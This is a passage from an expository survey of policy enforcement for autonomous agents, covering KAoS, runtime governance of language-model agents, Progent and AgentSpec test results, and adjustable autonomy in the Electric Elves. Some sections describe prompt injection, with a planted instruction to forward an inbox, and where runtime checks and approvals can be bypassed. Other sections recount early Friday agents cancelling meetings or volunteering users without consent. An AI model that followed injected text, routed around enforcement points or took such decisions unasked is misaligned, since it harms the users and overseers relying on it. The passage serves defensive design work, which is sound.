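A score also turns every policy into a recommendation, because the agent may pick a plan that breaks a rule the supervisor considered absolute. AOPL, a policy language that Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008, avoids this by distinguishing strict rules from defeasible ones, which allow exceptions. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) explains that a strict rule always overrides a defeasible rule that conflicts with it, and that policy writers can state preferences between defeasible rules.

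*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) gives an example that suggests why weights alone may not be enough. A drone ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere behind it. It has enough fuel to go back about ten nautical miles and still reach port. Jones and colleagues tested strategies that weighed the rescue against the return in 1,000 simulated scenarios. A well-tuned strategy did well on average, but in some cases the ship turned for home after already spotting the sailor.

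Most people would probably think the ship has a duty to complete the rescue at that point, although this is Jones and colleagues' assumption, since they didn't survey anyone. A strategy that allowed the ship to give up the search, but never to leave a sailor it had spotted, performed nearly as well on both goals. A TRAC supervisor could write this as a rule that applies only when the agent believes a sailor is in sight, but would have to think of it beforehand and give it a high enough priority that other rules couldn't outweigh it.

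### Interrupting the current task

Scoring can't resolve a situated conflict, because the plan the supervisor wants isn't among the candidates. Myers and Morley therefore let the agent assemble new candidates. If an unmet precondition blocks a plan, the agent looks for a *resolution plan* that would make the precondition true, and joins the two into a *proactive plan*. Programmers wrote both plans, but the agent combines them while it runs.

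The busy truck needs a free vehicle, and TIGER has two resolution plans for that: pausing the current task and ending it. If the truck pauses its survey, the proactive plan runs like this:

1. It pauses the survey and does any necessary clean-up.
2. It records the vehicle as free and the survey as waiting.
3. It records the vehicle as taken and the emergency as its current task.
4. It responds to the emergency.

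If it ends the survey instead, it records the survey as ignored and doesn't return to it.

A proactive plan has the features of both its parts. Both versions have the feature Adopt, and the resolution plan adds DelayCurrent if the truck pauses the survey or DropCurrent if it ends it. This lets the supervisor's rules distinguish between them. Counting the two original plans that a busy truck can use, the truck now has four options. The scores below again give the medical rule priority 5 and the survey rule priority 3:

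| Plan | Features | Score with the original rules | Score with both rules tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue the emergency | Adopt, Delay | +8 | −2 |
| Ignore the emergency | Ignore | −2 | −2 |
| Pause the survey and go | Adopt, DelayCurrent | +2 | +2 |
| End the survey and go | Adopt, DropCurrent | +8 | +2 |

With the original rules, the plan that won in the simpler example now loses to two plans that the supervisor probably didn't want. Queueing the emergency satisfies both rules because it counts as adopting the emergency and doesn't delay the survey. Ending the survey also satisfies both, because dropping a survey doesn't count as delaying it. In the last column, the medical rule also prohibits Delay and the survey rule also prohibits DropCurrent. The truck now goes to the emergency, but the scores don't determine whether it pauses or ends the survey. The supervisor could break the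 tie by adding a priority 1 rule against dropping surveys.

Clean-up can be difficult. A truck that has loaded supplies for a town can't simply abandon the delivery. It might first have to take the supplies to a local depot for another agent to collect. Many computer systems use a simpler method called rollback, in which they save a consistent state at intervals and return to it after a failure. But restoring the truck's data from an hour ago would not unload the supplies or refill the fuel tank.

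Agents that change the physical world need *forward recovery* instead, which means taking further actions to get from a half-finished job to a safe state. The right actions may depend on how far the job has got, what else the agent is doing and what has changed around it. In the worst case, programmers need a separate method for every combination, so three interacting tasks with five stages each would need 125 methods. Myers and Morley wrote TIGER's recovery methods by hand, which was practical because each task had fewer than five subtasks and the tasks didn't affect one another.

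Even if an agent can interrupt a task safely, the interruption may not be worthwhile. Myers and Morley describe three ways to decide. Programmers can write a formula that covers every possible conflict, which makes the decision automatic but forces them to compare things like a late survey and an injured person on one scale. Alternatively, the agent can ask the supervisor each time, which is flexible but creates a lot of work if conflicts are frequent. Or the supervisor can write policies for the clear cases, such as interrupting only for a higher-priority task when recovery is easy, and the agent can ask about the rest.

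Myers and Morley planned to adopt something like the third option, but TIGER used three fixed conditions. An agent considered interrupting its task only if the task wasn't nearly complete, the new task had at least the same priority, and some current rule recommended the proactive plan. Under a medical rule that prohibits queueing, allowing equal priorities could cause a truck on its way to one emergency to turn around for another of the same priority, and then for a third.

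### Checking policies in advance

All of these methods deal with a conflict only when it occurs. Myers and Morley contrast them with the *static checking* in Lupu and Sloman's 1999 work, where a program looks for conflicts when someone writes the policies.

A basic check doesn't require the program to understand what the policies are about. Each policy specifies who may or must act, what they act on, and which action they take. *Modality Conflicts*, a lecture slide from Imperial College London, lists three conflicts that can arise when two policies overlap in all these respects:

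- One requires an action and the other requires refraining from it.
- One permits an action and the other forbids it.
- One requires an action and the other forbids it.

Permission to do something doesn't conflict with an obligation to refrain from it, since nobody has to use a permission.

Such a check could have warned the supervisor about the medical and survey rules before any emergency, but it could also give many false alarms. Craven, Lobo and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, discuss a hospital where a patient's primary carer may read the patient's records, but nurses in training may not. A trainee who was also a primary carer would be both allowed and forbidden to read them. If the hospital never makes trainees primary carers, though, the conflict can't occur. Craven and colleagues therefore analyse policies together with a model of how the system behaves over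 time. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) presents a later tool that explains the causes of inconsistencies and ambiguities in AOPL policies to the policy's author.

Some conflicts depend on the state of the running system, so static checking can't replace the other methods. In *Policy conflict analysis for diffserv quality of service management* (Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues, 2009), network administrators usually resolve static conflicts by rewriting the policies. For conflicts at run time, they write resolution rules in advance and the system applies them automatically, because waiting for a person could be catastrophic for traffic that can't tolerate delay.

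### Rules about rules

When a check finds a real conflict, somebody has to decide which policy takes precedence. One simple convention is to always favor prohibitions. According to *Precedence*, another Imperial slide, administrators need this convention to revoke access rights, but it prevents them from allowing exceptions to a prohibition. Favoring the more specific policy allows exceptions and may be more intuitive.

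Policy authors can also write *meta-policies*, which are policies about other policies. *Meta-Policies*, from the same set of slides, gives the example that the same person may not both approve a payment and sign the cheque for it. A search for contradictions would miss this conflict because the two permissions are compatible.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, use meta-policies to govern AI agents. In one of their examples, an organisation prohibits the export of regulated datasets. Another policy permits an agent to export them if it has a credential from a compliance authority that the policy names. A meta-policy gives this permission priority over the prohibition. The rules produce these results:

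| Request to export | Matching policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated dataset, no credential | Prohibition | Denied |
| Regulated dataset, credential from another issuer | Prohibition | Denied |
| Regulated dataset, credential from the named authority | Both, and the permission has priority | Permitted |
| Unregulated dataset | Neither | Denied by default |

In the last row, the agent can't export a harmless file because the system denies anything that no policy explicitly permits, and the permission covers only regulated datasets. Somebody would have to write another policy to allow the export.

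This default also makes the prohibition redundant in the example, because an agent without the credential would have no permission anyway. The prohibition matters if someone adds a broader permission, such as one letting project members export their own data. The existing meta-policy doesn't cover that conflict, so someone would have to resolve it separately.

Joshi and colleagues compare their approach with two policy engines that companies already use. Open Policy Agent, by their account, resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads the rules, while in Cedar a prohibition always takes precedence. They argue that such engines can't express the export example. A policy author could probably get the same results by writing the exception into the prohibition itself, so the main advantage of a separate priority rule seems to be that a higher authority can change it and an auditor can inspect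 it.

Priorities between named rules also avoid the voting problem, since adding minor rules doesn't change which of the two named rules wins. But somebody has to identify which pairs need a priority, and twenty policies make 190 pairs. Static checking would help, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei, their policy language, currently lacks it. Their prototype also only simulates the credential check, matching the issuer without verifying a cryptographic signature.

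Priorities don't help when a single rule applies to several cases and the agent can't satisfy it in all of them. In another simulation by Jones and colleagues, a drone ship has standing orders to protect merchant vessels, but pirates attack four at once and the ship can reach only one in time. In 1,000 simulated scenarios, the ship did best when it combined each vessel's ransom value with the chance of reaching it in time, and less well when it went to the nearest or most valuable vessel. The order applies equally to all four vessels, so a supervisor who wants a particular choice has to specify in advance which facts the ship should compare, or choose the vessel during the attack.

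## Who enforces the policy if the agent cannot be relied on to follow it?

TRAC checks policies inside the agent, which is reasonable if one team wrote all the agents and trusts them, but weak if the agents come from several organisations, have serious bugs or might be hostile. The alternative is to check actions at an *enforcement point*, a place in the system that an action must pass before it takes effect. For example, if a truck's agent can reach the engine only through a separate program, and that program won't start the engine during a curfew, the truck stays where it is whatever the agent has planned.

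KAoS, a set of policy services that Bradshaw and others developed at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, works this way. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS* (2003), Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues contrast its policies with *norms*, another approach to controlling groups of agents. Designers usually fix norms in advance, or the agents learn and adopt them, and rewards and penalties enforce them. A KAoS policy can change at any time, and it applies even to an agent that hasn't agreed to it and doesn't know it exists. Where possible, KAoS blocks a forbidden action instead of penalising the agent afterwards. Even a very simple agent can comply, since it doesn't have to understand the policy.

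### How KAoS enforces a policy

KAoS policies are either authorisations or obligations, and both have a positive and a negative form. A positive obligation takes effect once a stated event has happened, and a negative one waives the requirement. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, give examples like the first three in this table:

| Type | Example |
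|---|---|
| Positive authorisation | A robot may ask current members of its team for help |
| Negative authorisation | Employees may not use another department's printers |
| Positive obligation | If a robot fails, it must notify its teammates |
| Negative obligation | During a drill, a robot that fails need not notify anyone |

Administrators write these policies in a shared *ontology*, a machine-readable vocabulary that defines classes of things and the relations between them. The core ontology covers general concepts such as actors, actions, places and groups, and developers add terms for their own application. They might define a radio transmission as a kind of action and a four-legged robot as a kind of robot. A rule about robots then applies to four-legged robots too, and KAoS can detect that a rule about robots may conflict with a rule about four-legged robots.

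A policy takes effect in four steps:

1. An administrator builds the policy as an English sentence, choosing each part from a menu of terms in the ontology.
2. A directory service looks for conflicts with existing policies.
3. The service compiles the policy into a simple table of acceptable values and sends it to the relevant *guards*. Each guard is a program responsible for one part of the computing environment.
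4. When an agent attempts an action that the policy controls, an *enforcer* intercepts it, describes it in the shared vocabulary, checks it against the compiled policies, and lets it through or blocks it.

The slow logical reasoning happens in steps 2 and 3, so the check in step 4 takes only a few milliseconds. The guards also keep their own copies of the policies, so if they lose contact with the directory service, they continue to enforce those policies but don't receive new ones.

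Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues describe two precautions in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*. First, the policy editor offers only actions for which an enforcer exists, so an administrator can't adopt a policy that nothing would enforce. In TRAC, a policy can fail silently if a programmer forgets to label a plan. Second, KAoS favors blocking when information is missing. If an enforcer can't determine where a message is going, it applies any prohibition on certain destinations and disregards any permission for certain destinations. If no policy applies, KAoS uses a default that administrators set for each group of agents.

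How well an enforcer works depends on where it runs. An enforcer in the operating system, or in the virtual machine that runs the agents, can control any program there, however it was written. An enforcer in an agent platform controls only the agents that register with it, and agents that don't register get very limited permissions.

Obligations are harder to enforce because an enforcer can block a message but can't block a failure to send one. If a policy requires an agent to report its status every five minutes, KAoS can watch for the reports and reduce the agent's permissions when one is missing. In some cases it can fulfil the obligation itself, for example by querying the agent every five minutes and sending the report.

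### Submarine reports from Arabello

KAoS had one of its main trials in CoAX, a research programme on military coalitions. According to *The coalition agents experiment*, CoAX ran from February 2000 to October 2002 and had twenty-six formal partners from the UK, the US and Australia. In its scenario, a fictional country called Arabello joins a coalition that is hunting a hostile submarine. Arabello will share what its underwater sensors detect about the enemy, but not about its own ships.

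Arabello's administrators begin with a policy that forbids all their agents from communicating with anyone outside Arabello. They then add a second policy with higher priority. It permits their intelligence agent to send reports to coalition members if a content filter identifies the subject as an enemy submarine. KAoS detects the conflict and replaces the first policy with three narrower ones:

- Arabello's other agents may not communicate with outsiders.
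- The intelligence agent may not communicate with outsiders who don't belong to the coalition.
- The intelligence agent may not send coalition members anything that fails the filter.

Once an administrator approves the change, KAoS sends each policy to the enforcers that need it, without changing the agents' own programs. The intelligence agent's enforcer receives the last two prohibitions and the new permission, and the other agents' enforcers receive the first prohibition.

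CoAX also included a malicious agent from another fictional country, Gao. The agent tried to overload the system, and a guard limited the computing resources it could use. The guard didn't need the agent's cooperation or any knowledge of its motives.

Speed and usability were bigger obstacles than the developers had hoped. In early tests, KAoS could find a conflict and split the policies in a fraction of a second, but adding a new policy to its reasoning program usually took about ten times as long. New users found the ontologies daunting, so the developers added the sentence menus. People also had trouble assigning meaningful numeric priorities. The KAoS papers don't report how often administrators wrote the policy they intended. The Arabello policy also depends on the content filter. If the filter misclassifies an Arabello submarine as an enemy one, a correctly working enforcer will still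 release the report.

### Why a prompt doesn't enforce anything

Many recent agents use a large language model to decide what to do. The model receives a task in ordinary language and chooses which tools to call, such as a database search or an email program. An operator can easily add a policy, such as "never send customer data outside the company", to the model's instructions (the *prompt*).

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such an instruction makes violations less likely but can't prevent them. The prompt is part of the model's input, so it changes the probability of each next action. But if the model still chooses to send the email, nothing blocks that choice before the email program carries it out. TRAC's filter, in contrast, removes a plan from the agent's options.

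Suppose an instruction reduces the chance of a forbidden email from 2% to 0.1% per task. An organisation that runs 5,000 tasks a day would then expect about five such emails a day instead of a hundred. Even five may be unacceptable if the emails contain medical records. An attacker can also try to cause failures deliberately through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. The model may follow those instructions instead of the operator's.

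Conventional access control prevents actions. An agent without access to the email program can't send email. But many tasks require both a database and email, and an agent with access to both can leak the data.

### When each step is allowed but the sequence is not

Kaptein and colleagues' solution is to judge each proposed action in light of the steps before it. They define a policy *j* as a function

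π_j(*A*, *P*_i, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent, along with registered facts such as its purpose. *P*_i is its path, the *i* steps it has completed so far, and *s*\* is the action it proposes to take next. Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The function returns the probability that *s*\* would violate the policy. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor can later reproduce a decision from the same inputs.

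Access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 otherwise.

Suppose an agent is preparing a quarterly report, and the organisation labels its data with a sensitivity from 0 to 10. One of Kaptein and colleagues' policies assigns a score to any action that sends data outside the organisation. The score is the highest sensitivity the agent has encountered so far in the task, divided by the maximum. All other actions score 0. With invented numbers, the task might go like this:

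| Proposed step | Access control | Highest sensitivity so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up competitors' prices | Allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Read unpublished financial results (sensitivity 8) | Allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Email the report to an outside address | Allowed | 8 | 0.8 |

If the organisation requires a person's approval for any score above 0.5, the agent has to wait for approval before sending the email. If it had sent the email before reading the financial results, the score would have been 0. For this policy, the enforcement program only needs to store the highest sensitivity so far, not the whole path.

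Because the policy doesn't examine the email's contents, it would also hold up an email containing only public prices if the agent had read the financial results first. This seems a sensible tradeoff for a rule that a program can check reliably, but it could become annoying in an organisation where agents read sensitive data all day.

Some violations involve more than one agent, which is why the function includes Σ. A bank may have to keep its advisory side, which knows about pending deals, separate from its trading side. If an agent on the advisory side reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, neither agent's own record shows the problem. A policy that uses the shared record can block the delegation.

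When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one:

*v* = 1 − Π (1 − π_j)

Here Π means the product of the terms for all the policies. The formula treats the policies as independent. Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, which is correct if they concern ten unrelated risks but far too high if they are ten versions of the same one. TRAC has a similar problem when a supervisor repeats a concern in several rules. The scores also may not be real probabilities. A score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of a violation, but Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has the data to check this.

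They also propose a budget for the expected number of tasks that end in a violation, but their definition counts only the score of a task's last step. If the system lets the email through and the agent then saves a file, that policy gives the last step a score of 0, and the leak doesn't count. To include the leak, the definition would have to carry earlier violations forward.

Policies took history into account before language-model agents existed. KAoS policies, for example, could deny access to anyone with two or more failed logins in the past five days. Kaptein and colleagues add a general framework but report no experiments. Two of the three work at Kyvvu, whose product they describe as a reference implementation.

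In that product, agents call the policy program before each step. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish *voluntary* compliance, in which an agent can skip the call, from *enforced* compliance, in which no action can run without it. The model can't skip the call if the surrounding software makes it automatically, but a policy that relies on the model to make the call is little better than a prompt.

### Permission with duties attached

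The system that Joshi and colleagues built, AgenticRei, makes the check outside the language model. Its policy language, Rei, dates from about the same period as KAoS and calls a waiver of an obligation a *dispensation*. AgenticRei handles each action in three steps. If an agent tries to install software on one of the company's computers, they work as follows:

1. *Extract.* A program between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, in this case the agent, "install" and the computer.
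2. *Evaluate.* A policy engine looks for matching rules and returns one of three verdicts: permitted, prohibited or denied by default. In this example a rule permits the installation but obliges the agent to notify the chief information security officer.
3. *Apply.* The intercepting program allows the installation and adds the text of the obligation to the result that the agent receives. If the verdict had been negative, the installation would not have run, and the agent would have received a message that it violated policy.

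The engine also denies an action if it crashes or takes too long to respond. This protects against unauthorised actions, but a fault in the engine can stop every agent that depends on it.

In AgenticRei, a separate component records each obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. For example, an agent that makes a large payment must file a report with the US financial authorities within 15 days, unless a dispensation applies because the customer is exempt. AgenticRei can guarantee that it records the obligation, but not that the agent fulfils it. The agent receives the obligation as text, so whether it complies depends on the language model, just as with a prompt, but with AgenticRei somebody finds out if it doesn't.

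The payment example also addresses a problem that Joshi and colleagues call *authority creep*. A company might start with an agent that needs confirmation for nearly everything, then gradually relax the requirements until the agent has far more authority than anyone decided to give it. If a policy sets the payment limit, raising the limit is a policy change that an auditor can trace.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, mostly for communication between programs. A language model usually takes much longer to choose an action. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues are still working on connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. They demonstrate it with example policies but don't test it against attacks.

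### How well do such systems work in tests?

AgentSpec and Progent, two other systems that check actions outside the model, have more test results. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Suppose a user often asks an agent to transfer money to their son Bob, but a colleague is also called Bob. A rule can trigger whenever the agent is about to make a transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have a language model re-examine the situation. The last is less dependable because it leaves the decision to a model again.

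Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, household robots and self-driving cars. They also had o1, an OpenAI language model from 2024, write rules:

| Test set | Risks covered | Main results | Results with rules by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode-Exec | 25 types of vulnerability in code | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | Identified 87.26% of risky code |
| SafeAgentBench | Household hazards such as fire and electric shock | Eliminated hazardous actions in ten categories | Identified 70.96% of hazards; 95.56% of its warnings were correct |
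| FixDrive | Situations in which a car breaks traffic law | Prevented all violations | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The rules that o1 wrote rarely stopped a robot unnecessarily but missed nearly three in ten hazards. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies, so a robot would go ahead with the actions the rules missed. Newer models might write better rules, but even the main results show only that rules can handle the kinds of danger in these test sets. A real household will have dangers that nobody listed.

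*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite default and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. A policy broad enough for every task would offer little protection, so a language model writes a new one for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. An attacker could trick this model as well, so a solver, a program that can decide logical questions about the rules, compares each proposed policy with the current one. A new policy takes effect automatically if it only removes permissions, but needs approval if it adds any.

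In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy lets the agent do nothing except search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The solver classifies the update as an expansion, and the approver accepts it.
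3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model now proposes limiting Slack messages to that name, which takes effect without approval.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the tool for sending email, the solver again detects an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Progent accounts for the agent's history by changing the policy after a step, whereas Kaptein and colleagues keep the policy fixed and use the history as an input to each decision. Progent's guarantee holds only if an update that removes one permission and adds another also counts as an expansion.

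Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. In the first set, AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. In the second, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful in both. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The approver can be a person or a setting that accepts or rejects every policy expansion, but the guarantee is worthless if the setting accepts them all.

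*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises what appears to be an earlier version of Progent. It objects that hostile text could cause an update to loosen the policy, but the solver and a careful approver should now prevent this. Two other objections still apply. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and it checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from giving the user a false or harmful answer in plain text.

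Each system's developers ran their own tests, and the results aren't comparable because the tasks differ. Still, successful attacks fell enough to make a good case for checking tool calls outside the model.

### What runtime enforcement can't do

An enforcement point can only apply a rule to events it can observe. If an agent writes a program and runs it as a single step, the enforcement point may register one action where the program performs hundreds. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such programs in an isolated environment that reports each operation separately, or restricting the agent's ability to run code. They note that enforcement assumes all of an agent's actions pass through the controlled environment. An organisation that rents an agent from another company may receive only a log of the agent's actions, so it could detect violations but not prevent them.

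Vague rules are also hard to enforce. Most employees would understand "Don't send anything that would embarrass the company", but a program needs a test that it can apply. The operator could replace the rule with a cruder one, such as a list of approved recipients, or use a classifier to estimate whether an email is embarrassing. The classifier brings back the uncertainty that enforcement was meant to remove. Even a precise rule may rely on uncertain labels. The quarterly report policy works only if somebody has labelled the financial results as sensitive. AgenticRei can automatically apply a ban on reading health information to new types of record, but only once somebody has declared that those records contain health information.

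Other violations can be detected only after they happen. A policy can check the wording of a database search, but not what the search will find. If the results contain secrets, the policy can stop the agent from emailing them, but the agent has already read them. Gradual changes in an agent's behaviour are also hard to catch, because each step can look acceptable even when the steps add up to a large change. Kaptein and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's record over many tasks with an earlier baseline, but someone still has to decide how much change to allow.

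Their framework also assumes that agents don't plan around the policies. They considered this reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but called it fragile. A policy could in principle score a simulated continuation of the task as well as the next action. But the simulation would have to predict what the agent will do, and it's unclear whether it could without making the policy's decisions unpredictable too.

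A policy can require a person's approval in cases that a program can't evaluate. Kaptein and colleagues give an example policy that blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless an approval appears earlier in the path. As worded, one approval would cover every later external action in the same task, so a stricter version should tie each approval to a particular action. The enforcement point can make the agent wait, but it can't ensure that the person answers in time or understands the request.

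## When should an agent hand a decision to its operator, and what if no answer comes?

Like any rule that makes an agent wait for approval, TRAC's consultation requirements work only if somebody answers, and the operator may be driving, asleep or out of range. Asking usually leads to a better decision because the operator knows things the agent doesn't, but it also interrupts the operator and delays the work.

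Early research on adjustable autonomy mostly assumed that the operator would reply promptly. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) lists several tests that earlier systems used. An agent might hand over a decision when it is very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, when it lacks the ability to decide, or when asking has a higher expected benefit than acting. Each test leads to a single choice between acting and asking. Scerri and his co-authors had built office assistants that made this single choice, and the results were so bad that they started again.

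### How the first Electric Elves failed

The assistants, called the Electric Elves, worked for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member of the group had an agent named Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was late, offered its user as a speaker for research presentations, and ordered lunch. Friday tracked its user's location, partly by GPS, and could send the user questions on a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone.

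Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user often knew the answer, but Friday had to guess from the user's location. If the user was late and Friday announced nothing, the other people were left waiting, but if Friday wrongly announced that the user wasn't coming, the meeting might go ahead without someone who was needed.

The first version learned from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two sets of rules, one for what to do and one for when to ask. When the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, and the user's colleagues waited too. The developers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if it had no reply after five minutes. When this version ran around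 the clock, it made some dramatic mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after the time limit ran out.

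The time limit made Friday decide in exactly the cases where it had learned to leave the decision to somebody else. The repeated delays had a different cause. Each followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else, and Friday didn't plan far enough ahead to choose one long delay.

### Planning who decides next

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence that determines who holds the decision and when it passes to somebody else. The sequence can also include actions that buy time. They write strategies as strings of letters:

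- *H* gives the decision to the human user, and *H*(5) does so for at most five minutes.
- *A* means that the agent decides.
- *D* changes the arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by delaying the meeting.

The first version of Friday initially waited indefinitely for an answer, which is strategy *H*. After the developers added the time limit, it followed *H*(5)*A*. Under *HDHA*, Friday asks, delays the meeting if it gets no answer, asks again, and decides alone if there is still no answer. The sequence stops as soon as whoever has control of the decision makes it.

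To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the *expected utility* of each, meaning its average value over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The calculation uses four ingredients:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EQ_e(*t*) | Expected quality of the decision that *e* (the user or the agent) would make at time *t*, taking into account both the chance of a mistake and its cost |
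| P(*t*) | Probability density of a reply at time *t*; the area under it from 0 to *t* is the chance of a reply by then |
| W(*t*) | Total cost of having no decision until time *t*; it grows until a deadline and then stays the same |
| D_value, D_cost | How much time a delay buys, and what the delay itself costs |

A decision that *e* makes at time *t* is worth its quality minus the cost of waiting for it. The expected utility of a strategy *s* is therefore

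EU(*s*) = ∫₀^∞ P(*t*) [EQ_e(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*

where *e* is whoever holds the decision at time *t*. For *HA*, in which the agent takes over at time *T*, the integral splits into two parts:

EU(*HA*) = ∫₀^T P(*t*) [EQ_H(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t* + [EQ_A(*T*) − W(*T*)] ∫_T^∞ P(*t*) d*t*

The first part covers replies that come by time *T*. The second is the value of the agent's own decision at *T*, multiplied by the chance that the user hasn't replied by then.

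A delay at time Δ moves the waiting cost back to an earlier and cheaper point on its curve. For a decision at a later time *t*, the total cost is

W(Δ) + [W(*t* − D_value) − W(Δ − D_value)] + D_cost

These terms are the waiting cost before the delay, the waiting cost since, and the price of the delay itself.

### A late user, worked through

Suppose a meeting is about to start and Friday's user isn't there. Using invented numbers, say the user's decision is worth 40 and Friday's 10. To replace the integral with a simple sum, assume that replies arrive only at ten-minute marks, with a 50% chance at each mark if the user hasn't yet replied. Waiting carries no penalty before the scheduled start. After that, the total penalty is 4 at ten minutes, 20 at twenty and 100 at thirty, when the others leave and the penalty stops growing.

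Friday could ask and wait indefinitely for a reply (*H*). It could ask and then act alone if no reply came within ten minutes (*HA*). Or it could ask and, after ten minutes without a reply, move the start to twenty minutes after the original time, which carried a penalty of 6. It would then ask again and act alone at the thirty-minute mark if there was still no reply (*HDHA*).

| When the user would reply | Probability | Ask and wait | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, ask again |
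|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1/2 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 20 minutes | 1/4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| 30 minutes | 1/8 | −60 | 6 | 26 |
| Later or never | 1/8 | −60 | 6 | −4 |
| **Expected utility** | | **8** | **21** | **28.25** |

The 26 in the last column is the user's 40, minus 4 for the first ten minutes of waiting, 6 for the delay, and 4 for the ten minutes after the new start. If Friday decided immediately, it would get 10. Asking and waiting is worse, even though the user's decision is worth four times as much as Friday's, because one time in four the answer comes only after everyone has left.

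The ranking changes if the user is harder to reach. With a 5% chance of a reply at each mark, acting immediately still gives 10, asking and then acting gives 7.5, and the strategy with the delay gives only about 1. With a 95% chance, the delay improves on asking and then acting by little more than 1, because Friday rarely needs it. In their own model, Scerri and colleagues also find that a delay is most valuable when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

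They also prove that an agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement. Conversely, they show that if waiting costs grow at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back, because it faces the same choice after an hour of waiting as it did at the start. A third result is that no single strategy is best in all situations. Scerri and colleagues tried random combinations of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy was to transfer the decision more than once.

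### Letting the agent choose its strategy

If an agent compared complete strategies in advance and chose one that suited a user in the office, that strategy could be wrong once the user left, because Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their workstation and an hour on a handheld computer. Scerri and colleagues therefore used a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of making choices one step at a time when the results are uncertain. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step.

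Friday's state includes the time, who holds the decision, whether they have replied, and where the user is. Its actions are to ask, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user will attend. An algorithm works out the value of each state from the values of the states that could follow it, and repeats this until the values settle. The result is a table with the best action for every state. (Researchers call this table a policy, in the reinforcement-learning sense.)

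The example shows how this works. Suppose ten minutes have passed without a reply:

- If Friday acts now, it gets 10 − 4 = 6.
- If it waits for as long as it takes, it gets 20 or −60 with equal probability, an average of −20.
- If it delays the meeting and continues as planned, it gets ½ × 30 + ¼ × 26 + ¼ × (−4) = 20.5.

So the table's entry for this state is "delay". If the delay cost more than 20.5 instead of 6, the entry would be "act".

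The real model had 2,800 states for each meeting. Among other things, it penalized rescheduling, keeping people waiting, and interrupting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a box on the screen. It gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty, so Friday could no longer postpone a meeting 50 times.

Users could also add rules that forbade or required particular actions or states. Some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others made it ask them in certain situations, which has the same effect as a consultation requirement in TRAC. The algorithm applied these rules first, then looked for the best strategy among those that remained. It also avoided any action that might lead to a forbidden state later.

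### Seven months in an office

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the four serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

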